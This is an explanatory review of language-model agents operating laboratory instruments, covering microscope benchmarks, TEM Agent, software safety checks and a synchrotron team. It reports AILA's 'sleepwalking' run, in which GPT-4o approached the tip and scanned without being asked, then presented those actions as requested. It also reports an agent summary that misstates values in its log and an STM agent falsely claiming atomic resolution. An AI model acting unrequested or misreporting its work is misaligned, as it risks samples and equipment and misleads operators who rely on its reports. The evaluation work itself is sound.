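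Some errors arose because the scans covered too narrow a range. The ordered form of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should give an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. A program that compared the two candidate patterns beforehand could have started the scan lower. To distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons, chemists can try neutron diffraction, which does not depend on electron numbers the way X-ray diffraction does. Other researchers had already used it on related phosphates to determine how nickel shares sites with zinc or cobalt.

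An elemental analysis of a pure sample could have shown whether calcium had entered the crystals of CaNi(PO₃)₄. The pattern alone cannot show this, because the compound's predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium. Most methods of elemental analysis, though, give only an average over everything in a mixed powder, and they cannot distinguish ordered from disordered crystals of the same composition. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes Ceder's extra evidence as showing that the compounds had the right ingredients, which would leave open whether the crystals were ordered.

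Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was interesting and deserved high-level publication. But she thought that until the software could handle atoms sharing sites, a knowledgeable person would have to work out what the laboratory had made.

### Later software, and more human checking

Ceder's group has since built a program, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), that looks for rival explanations of a diffraction pattern. It starts from known structures containing the sample's elements and adds phases one at a time, running a Rietveld refinement on each promising combination. By default, it stops adding phases when the fit improves by less than 2% or the combination reaches five phases. It marks missing and unexpected peaks, groups structures with nearly identical patterns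 and lists every combination that fits well.

This addresses the critics' main complaint about method. Fei and colleagues use a similar example, in which a chemist claims to have made a single mixed crystal and the program has to compare that claim with the possibility of a mixture of simpler crystals. But Dara is not meant to determine which atoms occupy which sites, so although it can present ordered and disordered candidates together, choosing between them requires an expert or another measurement.

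The A-Lab's next large dataset involved far more human checking. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,035 reactions, one for every pair of 46 precursors. Dara analysed the patterns, and people then accepted or rejected its results and redid the wrong ones by hand. Two experts independently graded each of the 1,351 scans, and a third decided when they disagreed. The published files include the raw patterns, the expert grades and Dara's alternative identifications, so outsiders can question an identification without reconstructing the pattern from a graph. But the grading took at least 2,702 expert assessments, and Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if it has to wait for people to analyse its samples.

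Other groups disagree about whether experts should still review the results. *AutoXRD* (2026) presents its language-model agents for diffraction as decision support with explicit checks, not as a replacement for expert review. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* aims for fully autonomous refinement, so that a laboratory or a large X-ray facility can act on the result immediately.

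*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a compromise for a laboratory that makes lithium compounds. During the campaign, the software accepted Dara's best-scoring identification, and language-model agents also saw how well it fitted. Researchers inspected all the patterns by hand afterwards. This later inspection can correct the published results, but it can't change the experiments that the agents already chose because of a wrong identification.

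## Testing language-model agents on two real microscopes

Before a laboratory lets a language-model agent run a microscope, it can give the agent tasks with known answers and count the successes. A team led from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi tested agents this way on an atomic force microscope, and two researchers at Carl Zeiss, the microscope manufacturer, did so on X-ray microscopes. The Zeiss researchers also asked whether success on one set of tasks predicts success on another.

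### An assistant for an atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a fine tip across a surface. The tip sits on a flexible strip called a cantilever, which bends as the tip meets bumps and hollows. A feedback circuit raises and lowers the tip to keep the force steady. The operator has to tell the software which cantilever is fitted, tune the feedback, bring the tip down to the surface and start the scan. Mistakes can blunt the tip or scratch the sample.

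*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), which operates an atomic force microscope (AFM) and analyses its images in response to typed requests. A language-model planner passes each request to one of two agents. The AFM handler controls the microscope by finding example code in a set of documents that leaves out the riskiest operations, then adapting and running it. The data handler works on saved images, using tools that tune the feedback or calculate friction and roughness. The language models handled only text, so they relied on what the tools returned and did not process the images themselves.

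The agents coordinate through fixed phrases. A reply marked "NEED HELP" goes to another agent, and "FINAL ANSWER" ends the session. AILA could not move the sample stage or align the microscope's laser, so people did those jobs.

In some of the demonstrations, the language model did less than the description suggests. When a user asked AILA to tune the feedback, the agent made a single tool call. A conventional search program then took 45 scans over about 19 minutes and found settings at which the forward and backward scans agreed well. In another demonstration, AILA is said to have decided by itself to correct the background of a graphite image. But the user's request mentioned that the features were very small, and the data handler had standing instructions to switch on the correction for very small features.

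### A hundred tasks on hardware

The team's test, AFMBench, consists of 100 tasks that AILA must carry out on the physical microscope. An easy one is to set the image width to 200 nanometres. A harder one is to capture an image with given feedback settings, open the saved file and find the highest point. Researchers checked the microscope's software and AILA's log, and gave 1 for a correct result, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a failure. They ran each task three times with each language model.

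| Language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% |

All four models came out in 2024 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. The methods and the failures remain useful because later tests face the same problems.

The scores are uncertain even as a historical record. An earlier version of the preprint reported only 20 errors in 100 tasks for GPT-4o. In the later version, the categories of GPT-4o's errors add up to 38.3% of runs, although the stated total is 29%. The 38.3% may include partly correct answers, while the 29% counts only complete failures. This is a guess, but it would make the average score about 66%, close to the reported 65%.

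Mandal and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do better, because it answers materials-science questions well. It mainly struggled to choose the right agent. In one run, the user asked it to open a saved file and count the squares of a grid. The planner gave the job to the AFM handler instead of the data handler, and the AFM handler began searching the microscope's documentation. In its successful runs, Claude never used the data handler. About half the tasks needed that agent, so much of the low score may come from this one repeated mistake. The team also tried connecting the model to its tools through a different standard, the Model Context Protocol, but it scored 37% on ten tasks, against 43% before.

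A model can therefore know a lot about a subject and still be poor at choosing tools, which limits what newer question sets can show. In *SPM-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.936 out of 1 on questions about scanning probe microscopy and GPT-5.5 scored 0.594, but neither model had to operate a microscope.

### Small changes in wording

Mandal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same kind of experiment, worded five different ways. AILA had to scan a graphite surface several times, pressing harder each time, and plot how the friction changed. It completed the whole task when the request was detailed or set out in numbered steps, but ran the wrong experiment when the request was short.

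Two of the failures came from changes to the request that a human assistant would hardly notice. The successful detailed request ended by telling AILA to write "NEED HELP" if it got stuck and to give the "FINAL ANSWER". When the team removed that ending, or put the two phrases in lower case, AILA failed to call the agent it needed and completed only part of the work. AILA's software uses these phrases as signals when passing work between agents, so the weakness probably lies as much in AILA's design as in GPT-4o.

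The comparison is imperfect because the short request asked for steps of 0.4 volts from 0.2 to 1.2 volts, which never land on 1.2. A person might have asked what the user meant. Still, a laboratory that tests an agent only with carefully written requests will learn little about how it handles the hurried ones that users are likely to type.

### Doing more than the request

In the most worrying failures, the agent did things nobody had requested. In one run, the user asked AILA to change the cantilever setting in the software to a model called Dyn190Al. GPT-4o changed the setting correctly. It then looked up how to bring the tip down to the surface, did so, looked up how to scan, and started a scan. Its final message listed all three actions as if the user had asked for them.

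Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent acts from memory instead of following the instructions. The behaviour may have a more specific cause in AILA's own prompt, which gives the AFM handler a procedure for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the surface if directed to, then scan. GPT-4o carried out all three steps in order, as though any request to change a setting were the first step in capturing an image, and it approached the surface without being directed to.

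In another run, the user asked for an image and a calculation of its friction. GPT-4o took the image correctly, then failed to analyse it and switched the microscope to a different measurement mode. *The autonomous microscope*, Körner's University of Jena news article about the project, quotes team member Lothar Wondraczek as saying that autonomous laboratory processes must do what is intended, "not what happens to be ›usual‹".

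Such departures were fairly rare. In the earlier version of the preprint, they made up three of GPT-4o's 20 errors. But at three per hundred requests, a microscope handling 30 requests a day would have about one departure a day. The graders were right to count any run with extra steps as a failure, even when the requested setting was correct, because a test that checked only the final setting would have passed the cantilever run.

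An agent's summary can also differ from the record. In the published log of a run on graphite, the tuning tool returned gains of about 177 and 8,338 for two of the feedback settings, but the agent's closing message gave 209 and 6,623. Someone who read only the closing message would not notice the difference. The log is abridged, so a later use of the tool may explain it.

### What newer models do better

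Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AFMBench with models from 2026. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute. It tests ten combinations of language model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics. Seventeen of the tasks involve scanning probe imaging. In one, the agent images a chromium oxide surface, counts its terraces and measures the height of the steps between them. The correct answer is nine terraces, with steps about 0.454 nanometres high.

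The instruments in this test are virtual: software uses recordings of real experiments to estimate what the instrument would have read at any setting the agent chooses. Across 1,850 runs, the agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysing them. Errors in operating the instrument accounted for about 1.5% of what was missing from the agents' work, and errors in quantitative analysis for about 36%. In the earlier version of the AFMBench study, faulty code caused most of GPT-4o's errors. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but newer agents seem much better at getting an instrument to take a measurement.

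To find out why the analysis was weak, Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean, complete data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 then met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-Codex met 81%, up from 44%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having to plan, measure and analyse in one long session, or from gaps in the data the agents had collected. Some of the improvement may also come from a slight change in the grading procedure between the two conditions.

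A score also depends on who writes the tasks. Cai and colleagues had software generate another 47 tasks from published papers, and a physicist reviewed the tasks. The agents averaged 3.07 out of 4 on these, compared with 1.88 on the tasks that experts had written.

Virtual instruments are safe and easy to reset, but they leave out much of what makes an experiment hard. In this test, the instruments did not drift, long measurements had no disadvantage compared with short ones, and bad commands could not break anything. *LabOSBench* (2026), another test on simulated instruments, has similar limits and cannot reproduce uncertain calibration or real equipment failures.

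### 105 versions of an X-ray microscope agent

An X-ray microscope takes images of a sample from many angles and combines them into a three-dimensional picture, a technique called tomography. Before a scan, the operator centres the sample, chooses the magnification and exposure time, and saves the settings as a recipe that the microscope can run.

Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents that do this on Zeiss's Versa microscopes. Both authors work for Carl Zeiss, which funded the study and supplied the instruments and software. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents can run its microscopes. The study's main finding, that test results have limited predictive value, is unlikely to help sales, so this interest matters more for the successful demonstrations. Johnson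 and Abshire have made the benchmark records and analysis code public, so others can check the statistics.

They tried 105 configurations, which differed in the language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.5, or GPT-4.1 or 5.1), the number of agents, the randomness of the model's output and the reference documents the agents could look up. The 53 tests ranged from a single action, such as moving the stage, to a complete workflow with imaging, analysis and a safe shutdown. A run passed only if it met every condition of its test, such as a correct measurement, the expected files, the use of particular tools or a time limit.

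Nearly every working configuration passed many of the simple tests, but most configurations failed several of the long workflows. Adding agents did not consistently improve results. Single-agent systems passed about as many tests as two-agent systems and used up to 10,000 fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) per test. On the 53 tests, the agents did about as well without reference documents as with them.

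Mandal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the number of agents, but their evidence is weak. They compared the two designs on ten tasks, and only GPT-4o did much better with several agents, apparently because it was less likely to confuse similar tools when each agent had only a few. The Zeiss comparison used newer models and more tasks, so it is the better guide for a laboratory building an agent now.

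Two-agent systems more often failed by exceeding the limits on time or number of actions, while single-agent systems more often failed because they completed the task without calling the exact tool the test required. The second kind of failure may reflect the test more than the agent, so Johnson and Abshire keep the result of every condition, not just the overall pass or fail.

### Predicting success on an unfamiliar task

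Johnson and Abshire used 1,949 recorded runs to test whether past results predict future ones. They trained statistical models to estimate, from an agent's configuration, how likely a run was to pass. They measured the quality of these predictions by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

ROC-AUC is the probability that the statistical model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen run that passed than to a randomly chosen run that failed, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose two runs passed, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed, with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2. The passing run has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

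The statistical model scored about 0.78 at best when predicting how new configurations would do on tests already in its data. The score fell to about 0.55, little better than guessing, when it predicted results on new tests.

Most of the earlier success came from differences in difficulty between tests. If two tests have equal numbers of runs, and 90% of runs pass the first but only 30% pass the second, a statistical model given only the test's name can score 0.81 by always rating the first above the second. It needs no information about which agent is better. For an unseen test, the model has no pass rate to use and must predict from the configuration alone. Johnson and Abshire found that the identity of the test was the strongest predictor, ahead of the choice of language model and the number of agents.

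The score of 0.54 from logistic regression fits this explanation badly. Logistic regression also received the names of the tests, so it ought to have picked up which ones were easy. The 0.78 came from a random forest, the more complex method mentioned earlier that averages many decision trees, so that score may depend partly on the choice of method.

A figure of 0.55 means that an agent's settings gave almost no indication of whether it would pass an unfamiliar test. It does not mean that the agents passed 55% of those tests, or that they failed at new work. The statistical model also had no description of the new test, such as whether it needed one tool or ten. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding such descriptions so that a laboratory could find out which configuration suits a particular kind of task.

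The data may also have hidden some real differences. The 1,949 runs cover at most 35% of the 5,565 possible pairings of 105 configurations and 53 tests. They also mix results from a simulator and several models of microscope, and the software changed during the study. A more balanced experiment might find that some settings carry over to new tasks, though probably not enough to make testing on the new task unnecessary.

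### Five tasks on a plastic cube

Johnson and Abshire then tested selected configurations, all using Claude Sonnet 4, on five tasks outside the original 53. The sample was a 3D-printed plastic cube about 29 millimetres across. The agents attempted each task three times. The correct answers came from known positions, caliper measurements and an expert's judgement.

| Task | What counted as success |
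|---|---|
| Set up the microscope and centre the sample | Stage within 0.1 to 0.5 mm of the known position, depending on direction; X-ray source and detector within 10 mm |
| Measure the cube | 29 mm in each direction, within 1 or 2 mm |
| Choose the exposure time | 5 seconds, within 0.25 seconds |
| Create a recipe and start the scan | Recipe file exists and the right tools start the scan |
| Count pores wider than 1 mm | Exactly 5 |

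In successful runs, an agent did everything from setting up the microscope to counting the pores. Moving the instrument and working out the imaging geometry were the more reliable parts, because the agent called tested tools that always do the same calculation and account for the microscope's calibration. Counting pores was the least reliable step, because the agent wrote new Python code each time to separate the pores from the plastic, and the results varied with the code.

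Johnson and Abshire recommend turning any calculation that a laboratory repeats into a tested tool. This should make the count more consistent, and it fits the finding by Cai and colleagues that analysis is the weaker half of an agent's work. But a fixed tool built to find round pores may miss a crack, so someone still has to notice when a sample needs a different analysis.

The criteria vary in how much they prove. The recipe task checks that a scan starts, but not that the images are any good. An agent would pass the pore count even if it missed one real pore and counted a speck of noise instead. Comparing the position of each pore with the expert's would catch that error. Three attempts are also few, since an agent that fails half the time will pass all three one time in eight.

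The researchers also used the system to scan a range of ordinary samples. The data were good enough for routine inspection, although scans of difficult samples, such as those with copper parts, showed the usual streaks.

### What a pass permits

If an agent passes a test, the laboratory has reason to let the same configuration repeat the same task on the same kind of instrument. Johnson and Abshire call this qualification. How many times a laboratory repeats the test should depend on how serious a failure would be. To be 95% confident that a task fails less than one time in 20, a laboratory needs 59 consecutive passes, assuming the runs are independent. That is practical for a stage movement but slow for a scan that takes hours.

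A laboratory can also rerun the tests whenever it updates the language model, a tool or the microscope's software, to see whether anything has stopped working. Even tests that almost every configuration passes are useful for this, though they don't help it choose between configurations.

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same prompt for preparing the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did not, so a laboratory that switches to a cheaper model has to qualify the agent again.

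Passing a set of test tasks doesn't justify giving an agent an untested task, even one that looks similar. It is also weak evidence of safety unless the test measures safety separately. *APEXA* (2026), which concerns agents that process synchrotron data, criticises AFMBench for having no systematic measure of safety or classification of physical consequences. A single success rate counts a failed pore count, which wastes an hour, the same as an unrequested tip approach, which may ruin a sample.

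### Faults outside the test

The test on the scanning tunnelling microscope at Boston College best shows how 2026 models cope with faulty equipment. Cheng and colleagues wanted an agent to recondition a poor tip by applying voltage pulses or gently pushing it into the surface until the tip could resolve individual atoms. Nobody can see the end of the tip directly, and the same treatment can sharpen it or make it worse. In one run, two identical pulses had opposite effects.

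After a human expert trained them, agents completed the task twice with no further messages from people. GPT-5.6 Sol took 71 minutes, and Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes with a different tip. An expert confirmed both results from the raw images. Both runs would clearly pass a benchmark, but two successes on one microscope can't establish a success rate.

The researchers then deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. It first reported that it could resolve the atomic lattice, and the operator had to reject that claim. It later noticed current spikes over smooth parts of the surface and suggested that the tip had a second point, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. It stopped after trying every procedure it had. That was sensible, since the operator then tried to rescue the tip and could not get full resolution either.

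With a new, straight tip, an agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean area, then gave up and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator turned the sample holder by 120 degrees to expose a fresh part of the surface, and the agent finished in 29 minutes with one mild treatment of the tip. The tip had probably been nearly good enough already, in which case the agent had misidentified the problem. The agent also could not turn the holder itself, because the software does not control that mechanical adjustment.

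A motor that moves the sample also jammed during the experiments. The operator told the agent about the jam and raised the drive voltage. The agent then commanded 6,000 steps, but later analysis showed that the sample had moved only about 6.5 nanometres. An agent that assumed the commands had worked would have treated the area it was imaging as new. Test designers could deliberately jam a motor or fit a bad tip without telling the agent, and give credit for stopping and asking for help as well as for finishing.

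## Microscopes operated by plain-language request

TEM Agent, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's Molecular Foundry, lets a scientist type a request that a language model then carries out on a transmission electron microscope (TEM). Johnson and Abshire advised laboratories to turn repeated calculations into tested tools, and TEM Agent applies that advice to the whole instrument. The model can act on the microscope only by calling tools that people have already written.

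The Foundry lends its microscopes to outside researchers, some of whom have had only a semester of coursework in the basics, according to AZoM's *DOE Facility Automates Nanoscale Material Characterization Using Electron Microscopy* (2026). Peter Ercius's group had already automated repetitive jobs such as imaging large numbers of nanoparticles. But those programs failed when anything unexpected happened, and users who couldn't program couldn't change them. For TEM Agent, the group kept the code and used a language model to choose which parts to run and in what order.

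### From a request to a dataset

*TEM Agent* (Wall, Pattison and colleagues, 2025; later published in *npj Computational Materials*) describes a system for operating a microscope through plain-language requests. The user types a request into a program on a laptop, which sends the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model with no extra training in microscopy. The model connects to the equipment through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving language models access to tools. An MCP server gives the model a list of approved actions. The model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server runs it and returns the result as text.

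TEM Agent has four of these servers:

- The microscope server reads and sets the focus, stage position and tilt, takes images and corrects the lenses.
- The detector server runs the 4D Camera, which records a full diffraction pattern at every point of a scan.
- The Crucible server searches the Foundry's database of past experiments and their settings.
- The Distiller server reads and annotates the records of 4D Camera data. The Distiller platform can also start processing jobs on NERSC's supercomputer.

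The computers that control the microscope have no internet connection. A separate support computer receives the model's requests and forwards them over the local network.

Each tool hides much of the detail from the model. The imaging tool, for example, runs about 35 lines of code to check the settings, link the detector and transfer the data. The model supplies a few inputs and receives the name of the saved file and some statistics, such as the highest brightness and the standard deviation, but not the image itself. Wall and colleagues tried sending images, but they took up too much of the model's context window, and the model interpreted them poorly.

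The model can still do a fair amount with the statistics. In one test, the user asked it to keep focusing until the standard deviation peaked, because a sharp image usually has more contrast. The agent changed the focus in steps of 20 nanometres, taking an image each time, until the standard deviation dropped, then went back one step. This method is sensible but fragile, because noise can also cause a drop. The agent reported a peak of 1,811.02, but a new image at the same setting gave 1,805.81. For routine focusing, TEM Agent has a fixed program, BEACON, that uses a more thorough statistical search.

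A harder demonstration involved ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the diffraction patterns of many overlapping spots. The operator deliberately puts the beam out of focus and has to choose how far, and how closely to space the spots. The agent first looked up successful scans in Distiller, partly from notes that earlier users had typed in by hand. It then called a tool that does the calculation:

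1. The fineness with which the camera samples each pattern, 0.0218 per ångström, fixes the width of the patch that software can reconstruct around each spot. The width is 1/0.0218, or about 46 ångströms.
2. The beam should be about a third as wide as the patch, or 15 ångströms.
3. For neighbouring spots to overlap by 85%, the beam must move by 15% of its width, or about 2.3 ångströms.

The experiment covered 16,384 positions in steps of 2.2 ångströms, with four patterns at each position, and took about 0.7 seconds of exposure. The agent added notes on the settings to Distiller. The final picture of a gold nanoparticle came from an offline reconstruction done after the agent had acquired the data.

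### Rotating the scan instead of tilting the sample

Like the X-ray tomography in the previous section, electron tomography needs images of the sample from many angles. The News International's *AI electron microscope* reports that on its first attempt at tomography, TEM Agent changed the scanning direction instead of tilting the sample. The beam scans the sample in lines, and changing their direction only rotates the image. Every image still shows the sample from the same angle, so the series contains no new information about depth.

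The two operations are easy to confuse in words. Wall and colleagues found that the model interpreted "tilt" and "rotation" inconsistently for different microscope settings. Scientists also have good reason to rotate scans, because the resulting images help remove distortions. In a separate demonstration, TEM Agent looked up the usual settings for a series of rotated scans and collected one. Rotating the scan was therefore an approved action that could not harm the microscope, and no limit on the beam or stage would have blocked it.

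The work continued after the difference was explained. As a more lasting remedy, TEM Agent gives the model a short background text that defines local terms and describes the steps of a tilt series, which are to change the stage's alpha angle by one or two degrees, refocus, take an image and repeat. Wall and colleagues say that such text reduced the confusion, but not that it eliminated it. The remedy also depends on someone knowing which words are likely to cause trouble. Checking the outcome would be more general. In a tilt series, the recorded stage angle has to change from one image to the next, and a few lines of code could stop the run if it doesn't.

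In the published demonstration, a person first set the stage height so that the sample would stay roughly in place as it tilted. The agent then wrote a to-do list and took images from 0° to 20° in steps of 5°. BEACON refocused after each tilt using only the central part of the image, which saved time and reduced the electron dose. The run shows that the agent can repeat the cycle correctly, but it produced only five images. Covering the same range in the one- or two-degree steps given in the agent's instructions would take 11 to 21 images, and a good reconstruction needs a much wider range of angles.

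According to a Molecular Foundry summary (2026), the tomography runs needed minimal human supervision. Berkeley Lab also claims, as reported by The News International, that the links to the database and the supercomputer cut turnaround from hours to minutes. Wall and colleagues demonstrate what the agent can do, but they give no success rate and no timed comparison with a human operator. They also found that repeating the same prompt led to different sequences of actions. They expect that task-specific software would probably outperform any agent in the near term, and they still want a human in the loop.

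### Dividing the work between an agent and fixed code

TEM Agent lets the model plan each experiment from a list of tools. Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tennessee divide the work more strictly in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*. Fixed code handles tasks whose correct output people can specify and verify without knowing how the experiment is going, such as fitting a curve, choosing the highest point on a map or enforcing a voltage limit. The agent handles decisions that depend on the scientific question, such as whether another measurement would help.

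They tested the arrangement on a ceramic related to the lead titanate films in an earlier section, using the same method, piezoresponse force microscopy. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system's only instruction was to "determine how local domain structure affects polarization switching dynamics". It also received a short description of the sample and the type of measurement, but nobody told it where to measure, which voltages to use or when to stop.

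The microscope first scanned an area of 15 by 15 micrometres. The agent then wrote code that turned this scan into three maps: polarisation state, distance to the nearest domain wall, and local variation in the signal. It also made a validity map marking scratches and other places where a measurement might fail. Excluding these places and the edges left 76.2% of the area available.

For each hysteresis loop, the agent named one of the three maps and asked for a high value, a low value or something different from the earlier sites. It never chose a coordinate. A fixed program did that by scoring every pixel:

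score = match with the request × validity × distance penalty

The penalty factor falls to 0.05 at a pixel already measured and recovers over the next five pixels. Suppose one pixel matches the request at 0.9 but has a validity of 0.5 because it is near a scratch, while another matches at 0.6 and has a validity of 1. If neither is near a measured pixel, they score 0.45 and 0.60, and the microscope measures the second.

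The first loop used a voltage range of ±3.5 volts, but it was noisy and did not fully reverse the polarisation. The agent raised the range to ±4.0 volts and then to ±4.5, which worked. It kept that setting for the remaining loops so that they could be compared. A fixed program reduced each loop to numbers such as its width and area, which the agent used to judge whether the loop was usable. It rated 11 of the 13 loops as good. Its fourteenth decision was to stop, well before the limit of 25, because new sites were adding little variety.

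Separate software checks rejected any plan with a voltage outside 1 to 8 volts, a scan wider than 30 micrometres or a tip movement of more than 40 micrometres from the stage's origin, and sent it back to the agent for correction. These limits serve the same purpose as the outer checks on the Mars rovers.

The arrangement also makes the run easier to audit. Slautin and colleagues rebuilt the program that picks coordinates and fed it the stored maps, and it picked the same pixel as in the original run for 11 of the 13 loops. When they removed the validity map, 10 of the 13 locations changed, and six of those moved to places with reduced validity, so the map had evidently kept the tip away from such places.

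The maps themselves are less repeatable. When Slautin and colleagues gave the agent the same image four times, it mostly chose the same physical ideas, but it often wrote different code to calculate them, and the values at individual pixels varied. The fixed program always finds the highest point on a map, but the agent may produce a different map on each run. Anyone checking such an experiment needs the agent's code as well as the coordinates.

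### Safe measurements that could not answer the question

The Tennessee experiment stayed within every limit but left part of its question unanswered. Places with a low polarisation score were nearly always close to domain walls, so either the polarisation or the wall could have caused any unusual loops there. To separate the two effects, the microscope had to measure a place with a low polarisation score far from any wall. The agent identified the problem and tried to find such a place at its seventh, eighth and twelfth decisions.

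Slautin and colleagues later searched the maps and found no usable pixel in the area that scored below 0.33 for both polarisation and closeness to a wall, or even below 0.50 for both. All three attempts were safe, but none could have succeeded. A program could have run the same search before the first loop, since the maps already existed and searching them took no microscope time.

The choice of sites also made the two properties harder to separate. Their correlation was −0.46 across the whole usable area but −0.71 among the 13 measured sites. The correlation between closeness to a wall and local variety was even stronger, rising from 0.64 to 0.91. The agent had covered low, medium and high values of all three properties, but the values tended to change together.

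Slautin and colleagues present the outcome as a strength, because the agent's final summary listed the missing comparison as a limitation. That is much better than a confident answer, and it gives the next scientist something to work on. But the agent stopped with 11 decisions unused, when it could have scanned a different area. More loops in the same place would have added little, as the paper says, but a new scan might have found the missing combination.

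The offset of the response in the loops varied with polarisation. It is less clear whether loop width varied with closeness to walls. The main text describes a systematic variation, but the graph's caption says there is no significant trend. The caption is the safer reading because there were only 13 loops, all from one area.

A fixed calculation can also give a wrong result if its input is wrong. In TEM Agent's ptychography run, the microscope displayed a camera length of 68 millimetres, but the calibrated value was 92. Camera length sets the scale of the diffraction pattern, and the width of the reconstructed patch is proportional to it, so a calculation using the displayed value would have made the patch 26% too narrow every time. Wall and colleagues put some calibrations of this kind in the model's background text. Settings borrowed from the database carry a similar risk, because a setting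 that worked for someone else's sample may be unsuitable for the new one even if it doesn't harm the microscope.

Wall and colleagues designed each tool so that misusing it would not damage the microscope or corrupt the database, but they make no such promise about the sample. Each image an agent takes to improve the focus adds to the sample's dose from the beam. Gold nanoparticles on carbon tolerate this fairly well, but a protein or a soft polymer would not.

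### Letting the agent write new procedures

A fixed list of actions also rules out experiments that nobody thought to include. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory could already automate their scanning probe microscopes, but they had to choose each voltage signal from a set of standard shapes and adjust its size or timing. *AEcroscopyWave* (Liu, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that lets an agent design the signal itself. Its example experiment tests whether earlier voltage pulses, and the delay after them, affect how the polarisation of a barium titanate film switches.

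A user describes the experiment in words, and a language model turns the description into a script. The model uses registered tools where possible and writes new code for the rest. Software at the microscope checks each job before running it, and accepts only registered actions such as moving the tip, registered sequences of actions, and custom scripts that a person has approved. A custom script must run without errors on a simulated microscope before anyone can approve it. Once a procedure works, the team can add it to the registry, and users can then call it by name without another review.

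The simulated microscope mainly catches faulty code. Liu and colleagues say that it simulates how commands run but is not yet a true model of the instrument, so a script could pass the simulation and still apply a pulse that damages the film. Whoever approves the script has to catch that and judge whether the new signal tests the intended idea. AEcroscopyWave is more flexible than TEM Agent, but less autonomous whenever it tries something new, because a person has to approve the script. Registered procedures avoid the wait for approval, but a procedure that a person approved for one film may not be right for the next.

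### Other instruments

Wall and colleagues expect their approach to transfer easily to instruments that already accept commands from other programs, such as many atomic force microscopes. Most of the work is writing and testing the low-level code, and adding an MCP server on top is fairly simple.

Some groups also let the model see the images. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, describe agents built on a model that handles both pictures and text. An agent can run the whole procedure, or a fixed program can run it and consult the model only at particular steps. The second option seems to suit routine work because the steps always run in the same order. At Argonne National Laboratory, an agent given plain-language instructions used live X-ray images to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?*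 (2026). Finding such a feature can take up much of a visiting team's time at an X-ray facility. The task also suits an agent because people can check the final image for the boundary.

Anthropic, whose Claude models are used in TEM Agent and the Tennessee experiment, released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. Under the standard, devices provide agents with descriptions of their functions and safety limits, which could spare laboratories some of the work of writing a separate description for each instrument. But a description doesn't enforce a limit, since a device could list a maximum voltage and still accept a higher one. A device's description also can't establish which measurement a scientist's question calls for.

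## A synchrotron experiment run by one scientist and a team of agents

At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a scientist working with a team of language-model agents kept changing what an X-ray instrument should look for while it was running. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe three such sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. Their system is called VISION-CC, short for Virtual Scientific Companion with Claude Code, which is Anthropic's software for letting language models write and run programs. The group kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves, then used these transcripts to work out who had proposed, decided and corrected what.

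### Mapping films of nanorods

The experiments took place at the Complex Materials Scattering beamline of the National Synchrotron Light Source II. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and a beamline is a measuring station that receives one of its beams.

The main sample was a film of tiny semiconductor rods that had self-assembled into ordered arrays. Such films could serve as sources of polarised light, because each rod emits light polarised mostly along its own axis. This only works if neighbouring rods point the same way, so researchers want to know where in a film the rods are aligned.

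The rods pack in two ways. Some stand upright, parallel to the X-ray beam, in a hexagonal lattice with 8.2 nanometres between rods. Others lie flat in layers 29.5 nanometres apart. Standing rods produce a scattering pattern with sixfold symmetry, while flat rods produce one with twofold symmetry. The direction of the peaks around the centre shows the orientation of the rods or the lattice.

The detector has to be several metres behind the film because the layers deflect the beam so slightly. By Bragg's law, at the team's wavelength of about 0.92 ångströms, layers 29.5 nanometres apart turn the beam by only 0.18°. On a detector five metres away, the first peak is about 16 millimetres from the centre. The standing rods form rows about 7.1 nanometres apart, and their first peaks appear about 65 millimetres out. A single image can therefore show both kinds of packing, which is useful because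 most spots on the film contained both.

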